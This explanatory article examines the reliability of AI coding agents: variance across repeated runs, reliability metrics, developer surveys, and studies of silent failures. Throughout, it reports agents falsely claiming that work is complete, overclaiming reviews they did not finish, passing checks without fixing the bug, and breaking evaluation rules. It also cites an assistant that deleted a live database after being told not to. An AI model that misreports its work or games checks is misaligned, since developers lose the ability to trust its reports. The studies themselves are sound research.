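A developer usually has one task and tries an agent on it once or twice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka designed their experiment around that situation. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They then scored each program on a million flights no agent had seen. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148.

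In the main experiment, three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each worked with two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each of the six pairings did the job 52 times with the same instructions, data and computing budget. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

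Someone who compared two pairings by trying each three times would have preferred the worse one between 28% and 44% of the time, which is one reason a sound evaluation needs so many runs. The same problem affects upgrades. When the researchers switched the three agents to a larger model from the same family, the average score rose by 0.0091, far more than chance could explain. Yet in a comparison of one run with each model, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. Some reports that models are getting worse could easily come from developers who upgraded, tried the new model once and saw a worse result.

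Repeated attempts help anyone who can tell which one is best. Keeping the best of three rule-abiding programs raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. But the score alone didn't always identify the best attempt, because ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A developer who reruns an agent until the tests pass takes a similar risk, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass.

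The study covered only one task, and an unusually open-ended one. There are far more ways to tune a prediction program than sensible ways to replace a dollar sign in a username check. The models were also cheaper and weaker than those at the top of the benchmarks. The results are good evidence that a handful of personal trials can't rank agents on work like this, but they don't show how much leading models vary on small fixes.

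### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the broadest claim about consistency. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, their name for the average success rate. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four dimensions:

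- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money;
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request, a renamed data field or a tool that times out;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

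Consistency is the average of three scores, for outcomes, steps and resources. The first of these is the most relevant to pass^k. If p is the share of runs at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Agent A would score 0.36 and Agent B would score 1.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy, and averages the results for three kinds of change:

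robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 1. With c as that confidence, and y as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The overall score gives these three dimensions equal weight:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

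The total excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database after being told not to.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench, whose designers introduced pass^k, simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Because 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, the researchers kept only the other 26. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% accuracy on the original tasks and 71.8% on the corrected set. The model's predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

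The researchers ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its choice of words. Runs still differed, because tiny rounding errors vary with the load on the provider's computers, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take different steps. At the higher temperatures that many products use, agents may be less consistent than they were in these tests.

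Google's models illustrate the main finding. (The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model.)

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

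Gemini's accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points in eleven months, while its reliability rose by 0.04. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper, the newest models fit the same pattern, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model, so it is several releases behind the models developers now use.

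The separate dimensions are more informative than the total. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Almost all the agents coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to wording, which matters to developers who type hurried requests. On GAIA, rewriting the questions in the casual, typo-ridden style of real users lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by about 14% in relative terms, which would take it from 76% to roughly 66%.

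Agents have also become better at judging how often they succeed, but not at judging which attempts failed. The researchers measured the second skill as the chance that an agent had expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, averaging 80.0% over the two benchmarks, but it scored only 0.54 on this measure, so its confidence would barely help a developer decide which results to check.

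### How much the result depends on the formulas

Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model, succeeded in only 16.7% of its runs on average but still scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most reliable agent scored 0.87. Since even an agent that usually fails can score 0.69, reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy does. Robustness limits it further, because it makes up a third of the reliability score and was already above 0.9 for most models. A rise of 0.04 in reliability is therefore not comparable with a rise of four percentage points in accuracy.

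The overall ranking also depends on the equal weights. GPT-5.5 ranks sixth overall on the tracker, but second in predictability and about eleventh in consistency, level with Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who wants the same job done the same way every time should give consistency more weight than one who mainly wants a warning when something has gone wrong. An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on research papers, also asked whether some of the twelve underlying measures overlap, which would mean the total counts the same strength twice.

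Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that wouldn't rise automatically with accuracy, but they only partly succeeded. As every task's success rate p approaches 100%, (2p − 1)² approaches 1, so an agent with 99% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96. Predictability also depends on accuracy, because an agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

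An agent that fails most tasks can become less "consistent" by improving. If its success rate on every task rises from 20% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.36 to 0, and returns to 0.36 only when the success rate reaches 80%. Models that initially failed most tasks had to go through this dip, which probably accounts for some of the flat trend. Reliable failure also scores the same as reliable success. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, with 12.9% accuracy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

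pass^k doesn't have this problem, and the published figures are enough to work out pass^2. Accuracy equals the chance that two runs both succeed plus half the chance that they disagree, and outcome consistency fixes how often they disagree. With five runs per task,

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

The last column of the table divides pass^2 by accuracy, which gives the chance that an agent repeats a success.

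| Model on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | Second success after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 71% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

By this measure, Google's models became much more consistent. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, pass^2 rose by 27 points, slightly more than accuracy did, and the chance that the model would fail a task it had just completed dropped from 16% to 7%. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but somewhat less likely to repeat a success, so someone who switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 could have seen better results on average but found the new model more erratic.

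The study's overall reliability score therefore makes progress look slower than it is for a user who cares whether an agent can do the same thing twice. Agents haven't become much better at recognizing their own failures, however, and some recent models are much less consistent than their accuracy would suggest.

It is unclear how far these results apply to programming, because neither benchmark involves repairing software. A coding agent can run a project's tests and correct itself, which should make its results more consistent than those of an agent searching the open web. It also has more freedom than an airline agent with a fixed set of booking tools. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, expect that others could give quite different results, and have not yet tested Claude Code or Codex. SWE Atlas is a better guide for coding. Its pass^3 scores have kept pace with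 pass@1, although the comparison covers only two pairs of models.

### The case for measuring consistency separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs its own measure because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, although a model that always succeeded would automatically be consistent. Of two agents with equal accuracy, one may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its users can identify and avoid, while the other fails on a different group each time. Only the first is easy to debug or to deploy with suitable precautions. Agents A and B are an example of this, and SWE Atlas has a real one. In the minimal harness, Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher pass@1 than GPT-5.4 (38.9% against 38.0%) but a lower pass^3 (27.1% against 28.9%). Both differences could be chance, but they show how the choice of measure can change which model looks better.

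In *New Paper*, an essay written for the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong. They say accuracy might become so high that nobody minds if the remaining failures are unpredictable. They doubt this will happen for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, because they think those agents need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect it to, because they think, much like Gorman, that each further tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

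Holding coding assistants to a lower standard than unattended agents is fair as far as safety goes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. But that standard doesn't account for the time the review takes.

Running the agent twice and comparing the results would catch some failures without a full review. If the task has only one correct result and the two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of success, because an agent can make the same wrong fix every time. In the online shop, five runs could all block the second reminder because the agent lacks the same fact each time.

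## Failures that look like success

When the agent in the online shop blocks second reminders, it gets the job wrong but reports that the job is done. The developer would probably agree for a while, because the duplicates do stop. This is a silent failure, in which the agent presents a wrong result as complete, with no crash, warning or admission.

The agent could have failed at the same task in ways that are easier to deal with:

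- Its change could crash the mailing job, which somebody would notice the next morning.
- It could refuse honestly, saying that nothing in this code sends a reminder twice and that the cause probably lies elsewhere.
- It could deliver an incomplete result and report it as such, for example by adding a log of which server sends each reminder and saying that the cause is still unknown.

From each of these, the developer can see that there is still work to do, and the refusal even contains a hint about the second server. After the silent failure, the developer may learn of the problem only when a customer complains about a missing reminder, perhaps weeks later.

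### The cost of finding them

Suppose an agent does 100 small tasks that would each take a developer 15 minutes, and gets five of them wrong. If the failures are obvious, the developer can redo those five tasks in 75 minutes. If they look like successes, the developer has to check all 100 results to find them. At five minutes per check, that adds 500 minutes, for a total of 575, or nearly ten hours. Halving the failure rate would save only about 38 of those minutes, because the developer would still have to check everything.

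The developer could also skip the checks and accept some damage. If 5% of results are silent failures, a five-minute check is worthwhile when an undiscovered failure would waste more than 100 minutes on average. At 1%, the threshold rises to 500 minutes. As models become more reliable, developers can therefore eventually stop checking low-stakes work, but code that handles payments may need checking for much longer.

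Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured part of the time and effort lost to such failures in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using logs of real programming sessions. They traced 286 cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of agent time, though the median agent time was 5.6 minutes. These figures leave out the developer's own reading and thinking, and any time before somebody noticed the problem.

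In response to one fairly ordinary request, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the developer to search again to see everything. But the web page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default, so nothing changed.

### Twiss's missing column

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, believes that newer models are more likely to fail silently. His article *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, published by IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, describes a simple test. Twiss wrote a short Python program to load a table and create a new column by adding 1 to the values in a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so the program stopped with an error.

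Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT and asked each one to fix it, returning only finished code without commentary. No code could fix it, because the data was missing. A good answer would have said so or helped the user find out. He ran ten trials per model, with these results for three of them:

| Model | What it did in ten trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Explained three times that the column was probably missing, added error handling for a missing column six times, and repeated the original code once |
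| GPT-4.1 | Listed the table's columns nine times, with a comment suggesting that the user check for the missing one |
| GPT-5 | Added 1 to each row's position in the table, all ten times |

GPT-5's program runs and fills the column with numbers that look reasonable, but any later calculation that uses them gives a meaningless result. Twiss repeated the test on Claude models and saw a similar trend, with newer versions sometimes solving the problem and sometimes hiding it.

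GPT-5's result of ten out of ten leaves little doubt about how it handled this request, but the test covered only one request. The ban on commentary also discouraged the most honest answer, and GPT-4 gave its three clearest explanations by ignoring that ban. A model that followed instructions more closely could therefore do worse on this test. A coding agent would also have an advantage over a chatbot, because it could open the file and check the column names.

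Twiss's test uses an impossible task, so it can't show whether models have become worse at possible ones. A program that refused every request would get a perfect score on it without being able to complete any ordinary task. Testing for a general decline would require giving old and new models many ordinary tasks as well as some impossible ones. Twiss's test does show that a newer model can handle a particular kind of bad request worse than its predecessors did, even if it is better at most other things.

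Twiss thinks this happens because companies train models on whether users accept their code. As more beginners use these tools, more users accept anything that runs, so the models learn to produce code that runs. This is an educated guess, and his test doesn't address it. There is better support for the related idea that the fault lies in how training attempts are graded. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Such grading could have this effect without any influence from beginners.

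The code an agent writes can also hide problems once people are using it. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, lists several ways this happens, such as catching an error and carrying on, or returning an optimistic value after an operation fails. A reminder program written like this might lose its connection to the mail server and still record every reminder as sent. The list draws on patterns engineers notice when they use AI tools extensively, so it is more useful as a checklist for reviewers than as evidence of how common the problem is.

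### The same wrong patch five times

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for silent failures on a larger set of tasks, all of which had a solution. Mehta took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, and had four models attempt each task five times in the same minimal harness. The main results compare how often an agent submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the benchmark's tests.

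| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five wrong patches | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. Gemini submitted patches least often but passed more often than GPT-5, so judging the two models by how often they submitted a patch would favor the worse one. Some of Gemini's failed runs used up all their steps without submitting anything, which wasted money but made the failure easy to recognize.

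Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" only for tasks with five wrong patches out of five. But a developer who runs an agent once would be just as misled by a single wrong patch on a task the agent usually gets right. GPT-5 produced 44 of those, in addition to the 95 on the 19 tasks where all five patches were wrong. On the other hand, Mehta counted submitted patches regardless of what the agent wrote alongside them, so a wrong patch with a warning would still count as silent.

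Each model's results clustered at the extremes, with all five runs of a task passing or all five failing. If GPT-5's chance of success had been 44% on every task, it would have failed all five runs on about three tasks, rather than the 19 it did. This clustering keeps pass^k fairly close to the average success rate.

The wrong patches for a task also resembled one another. GPT-5's wrong patches had an average text overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. That baseline is weak, because patches for different tasks edit different code, and even correct patches for the same bug would have a lot in common. An overlap of 0.27 also means much of the text differed.

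Mehta's individual cases are more convincing. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, silently converted certain arrays to another type when users added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the four lines that did this. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times.

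Faulty tests could produce the same pattern, because a test that rejects valid solutions would reject similar patches every time. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about a sixth of Verified, or about eight tasks in a random sample of 50. Mehta's tasks also included eight that no model ever solved, though the match may be a coincidence. GPT-5 failed every time on 11 other tasks, each of which another model solved, so most of its repeated failures were probably real even if all eight unsolved tasks were faulty.

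Mehta tried two changes to the instructions. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing any code. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. An agent that has misread a bug report can state its misreading clearly and then act on it. The second change told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first, and its success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%. The number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16, but gains of four to six points on three of the projects were offset by losses of eight to ten points on the other two.

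In a separate experiment, Mehta applied the human fix to ten tasks before the agents started, then gave them the original bug reports. The agents should have noticed that the bug was gone and submitted nothing, but all four models submitted a change in 60–90% of their 50 runs. The bug reports had led them to expect a bug, and some of the edits may have been harmless, because Mehta counted any non-empty patch. Still, developers sometimes hand over a bug that a colleague has already fixed, and they would want to be told. GPT-5, which did so badly on Twiss's missing column, was the only model that often stopped without making a change, in 40% of its runs. How honest a model appears can evidently depend a great deal on which impossible or unnecessary task it gets.

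These models are now old. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026 and the other three from 2025, and later models pass nearly all of Verified's tests. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents fail. The finding that agents repeat their misreadings may still hold, but somebody would have to test it on newer models and harder tasks.

### What a report of completion is worth

More recently, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) reported results for nine models on 69 long tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 steps. A typical step is to upgrade a working interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.3 to 5.4. The agent starts each step from its own earlier code and has two to four hours to finish. Hidden tests then determine whether the step passes.

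The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' closing messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. The agent cited the time limit in only 3% and gave no report in the remaining 19%. The agents usually had plenty of time left. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed.

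Agents also reported 73% of the steps that passed as complete, without naming a shortcoming, so such a report is only weak evidence that a step passed. The table compares the failure rate for all steps with the rate for steps the agent reported as complete.

| Model | All steps that failed | Failed when reported complete with no shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
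| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of those where it claimed success. Grok 4.7 failed almost as often when it claimed success as it did overall. Opus 5.5 named a specific gap in 68% of its failed steps, so at most 32% of its failures, or 14% of all its steps, could have gone unreported. Across all nine models, 34% of steps failed but came with a report that mentioned no problems.

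The 52% figure probably overstates how often the work was wrong in the ordinary sense. In about a fifth of the steps, the agent had to make existing code faster, and it failed unless its code ran faster than the benchmark's own solution. In most failures on those steps, the code was correct but not fast enough. The labels came from one of the tested models, which might have judged reports written in its own style more generously. A second round of labelling agreed with the first 94.5% of the time, but the labels could be consistent and still be wrong. These tasks also aren't routine, and an agent has many more chances to miss something in an interpreter upgrade than in a five-line fix.

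Reports from everyday sessions are often unreliable too. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 435 reports, whether or not a developer had complained, and compared them with logs of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A false claim can be minor, so this figure is not a silent failure rate. In one of their other cases, an agent had done the work correctly but miscounted the items on a to-do list.

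Software can also check reports against the logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. A tool like this could greatly reduce the work of checking, but it would help less when an agent misunderstood the request and then accurately reported what it did.

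### Tests that repeat the agent's misreading

Agents often run tests before they report success, and passing tests may reassure a developer even when the agent has misunderstood the request. When the agent writes the tests itself, it bases them on the same reading of the request as the code. An agent that takes "stop the duplicates" to mean "send at most one reminder a day" will write code that blocks the second reminder and a test that checks that only one is sent. The test can catch a coding mistake, such as comparing the wrong dates. But if the developer meant something else, neither this test nor more tests of the same kind will reveal the misunderstanding.

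Zeng and colleagues found this in many of the failures they examined. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and had the official standard for a command that moves messages between folders, but it reversed the command's two inputs to match a test it had written. In another, Fable 5.1's web layout program passed every public test but miscalculated the size of some elements. Two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests.

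In runs that passed the same steps, the agent tended to check its work against something it hadn't written. In one run, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, and the change sent two web requests to the wrong place. In another, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the program's behaviour with that of the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. Developers can sometimes give the agent a reference to compare with, such as last month's correct report or an old version of the program. For a new feature, the only reference may be the developer's own idea of what it should do.

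Even a test written by someone else can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django bug in which a command's progress messages didn't appear immediately because the "flush" operation, which should have pushed them to the screen, had no effect. Qwen3-Coder, a small open-weight model, made Django flush after every write but left the flush operation itself broken. The official test writes a message, calls flush, writes another message and then checks whether any flush has happened. The automatic flush after the first write was enough to pass, and the agent reported a fix. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and called flush directly, no new flush was recorded. The patch also broke any output that supports writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

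### Rarer, or a larger share of what remains

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of silent failures in real work. The team collected 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. From February 2025, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

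The growth in that share is uncertain because it is statistically significant in the combined data but not within editor or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so part of the rise may come from that shift in how people use agents.

Misreporting can make up a growing share of developers' objections while becoming less frequent overall. If objections fell from 16 to 8 per hundred messages and the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreporting would fall from 3.2 to 2 per hundred messages. Tang and colleagues' data fit this pattern better than they fit an increase in misreporting. But the data cover only failures that a developer noticed and objected to. If agents' mistakes became harder to spot, or developers checked less carefully,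 the logs would show the same apparent improvement.

Comparisons between models avoid this problem, but they don't agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would be a large improvement, but the figures come from Anthropic's test of its own models, and Sonnet is a cheaper line than Fable.

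Smyth and colleagues found much less honesty when they asked twelve models, including Fable 5, to review collections of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

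Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. But those models are all from roughly the same generation, so the comparison can't show whether honesty has improved over time. The researchers also deliberately made the jobs demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that makes a small change to one file has far less opportunity to skip anything.

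*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false claims of success on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 76% of failures came with such a claim. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents said they had finished after very little exploration. If the same is true of programming, failures on routine tasks could be rarer than failures on hard ones but more likely to be reported as successes.

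## What developers' reports can and cannot show

Developers can't report a silent failure until somebody discovers it, so their complaints about coding agents leave out some of the agents' worst mistakes. Their reports also leave out most routine successes, because developers have little reason to mention them. These reports are measurements, like benchmark scores, and their errors deserve the same scrutiny.

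### From failures to reports of failure

Suppose developers judge an agent by the runs they remember. Let F be the share of runs that fail, d the share of those failures that the developer notices, a the chance of remembering a noticed failure, and b the chance of remembering a run that seemed to go well. An unnoticed failure counts as a run that went well. Then

remembered failure rate = F d a / (F d a + (1 − F d) b)

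The table uses invented values, with developers remembering 90% of the failures they notice and 20% of everything else.

| True failure rate | Failures noticed | Remembered failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 16% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 5% | 40% | 8% |

In the first row, the remembered failure rate is three times the true one. This is a serious error for anyone who wants to know how often agents fail, but a constant bias like this wouldn't hide an improvement, because halving the true rate also roughly halves the remembered one.

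The last two rows are more troubling because F and d appear in the formula only as a product, so we can't tell from reports whether an agent fails half as often or its failures are half as easy to notice. Some evidence suggests that polished work hides mistakes. In *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026), reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. Those were drafts rather than programs, but tidy code with a confidently worded summary could easily have a similar effect.

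### What the surveys asked

The largest regular survey of programmers comes from Stack Overflow, a website where they ask and answer technical questions. In 2026 it collected 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between June 23 and August 5, as Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, reports. Fewer than half of the respondents, 14,304, answered the question about how far they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work. Stack Overflow (2026) gives these results:

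| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow changed its question about trust in AI between 2025 and 2026, so the two results aren't directly comparable. For 2026, it adds up the four answers that begin with "trust" to get 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". It found 33% on the trusting side, which doesn't quite match the 31% in the newer report, and 46% on the distrusting side. A developer who somewhat distrusted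 AI in 2025 could have answered in 2026 that they trust it "when the output is easy to verify" without changing their mind.

A question that changed less gives a better idea of the trend. The share of respondents with a favourable attitude to AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, and the unfavourable share rose from 20% to nearly 22%. The favourable group also became more enthusiastic, with "very favourable" answers rising from 23% to 32%. Opinion may have improved a little, but by much less than the jump from 31% to 87%.

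Differences in wording can also make two surveys from the same year seem to disagree. DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organizations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. One question in DORA's *Survey Questions* asks how much respondents had trusted the quality of AI-generated code in the previous three months, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 30% answered "a little" or "not at all". DORA's scale has no option for active distrust, so it isn't surprising that Stack Overflow found more distrust.

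Whether DORA's surveys show trust in AI rising or falling depends on how the answers are added up. TechTarget (2025) reports that the low-trust share fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but also that the share who trusted AI at least "somewhat" fell from 87.9% to 70%. The two 2024 figures can't both be right as described, because they add up to 127%. The 87.9% presumably includes people who answered "a little". Counted the same way in both years, the share who trusted AI at least "somewhat" rose from about 61% to 70%.

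None of these questions measures how often an agent fails. The closest is a list of frustrations in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, from which 66% of respondents chose AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" and 45% chose the extra time spent debugging AI-generated code. Developers could choose the same option whether they had the problem once or every day. An agent that failed at 1% of tasks would fail at least once for over 99% of developers who gave it 500 tasks in a year. The 66% figure is therefore good evidence that the problem is widespread, but almost no evidence of the failure rate, and it could stay high even if agents improved for years.

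In the same survey, 69% of agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved their code quality. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) also gives fairly positive figures for ordinary work: 69% of respondents use AI to generate code in areas they know well, and about 75% rate it useful or very useful for implementation. A tool can fail often and still be useful if its mistakes are easy to find. Many developers seem to see agents this way, since the most popular answer to the trust question was that trust depends on easy verification.

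In 2025, Atlassian, which sells software for managing teams' work, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. Of the developers, 68% said AI saved them more than ten hours a week across all their work, not only coding (Atlassian, 2025). In 2026, the share reporting savings of ten hours or more was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

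People probably can't estimate how many hours AI saves them. They have to compare a real week with an imagined week without AI, and the imagined week changes as they forget what working by hand was like. If these answers were accurate, AI would have gone in one year from saving most developers very little to saving two-thirds of them 10 hours a week, then lost most of its value the next year, even as models improved on nearly every benchmark. Some of the fall may still be real, because checking and correcting a growing volume of output takes time, which the leaders' answers seem to reflect.

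### Who pays for the survey

A survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes found that coding agents had sped up writing code but had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that Coleman Parkes did the work for Undo, which sells tools for finding the root causes of software faults. Undo therefore has a commercial interest in the finding about debugging.

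Companies that report on developers' experience often sell products related to their findings. Sonar, which sells software that checks code, reports in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that verification is a new bottleneck, based on about 1,100 developers recruited partly from its own user community. GitKraken, which sells engineering leaders a product for measuring their teams, wrote in *State of AI* (2026), "Everyone feels faster. Almost nobody can prove it". Google, which sells AI models, reports through DORA that more than 80% of respondents have become more productive.

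A sponsored survey can still be accurate. The Undo survey agrees with much better evidence that agents' mistakes can be hard to find, and an outside research firm presumably counted the answers correctly. A sponsor is more likely to influence who is asked and what they are asked. A company that sells debugging tools will ask a lot of questions about debugging, and will probably want to hear from people with large, complicated programs. Such a survey is evidence that a problem exists among the people it covers, but it isn't a good basis for judging whether debugging is a bigger problem than, say, unclear requests, or how often agents fail at small jobs.

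### An early complaint and some later ones

*Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* is one of the best-known statements of the complaint. A writer called lc posted it in March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers. lc had co-founded a company that uses language models to search code for security flaws. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had improved its product dramatically. The company then tried almost every major release. The next two versions of Claude brought small gains, but none of the others made a significant difference to the company's private tests or its developers' ability to find bugs. Other founders told lc similar stories. lc suspected that the companies making the models might be cheating on benchmarks, that benchmarks might not measure usefulness, or that the models had abilities they didn't use on the tasks they were given.

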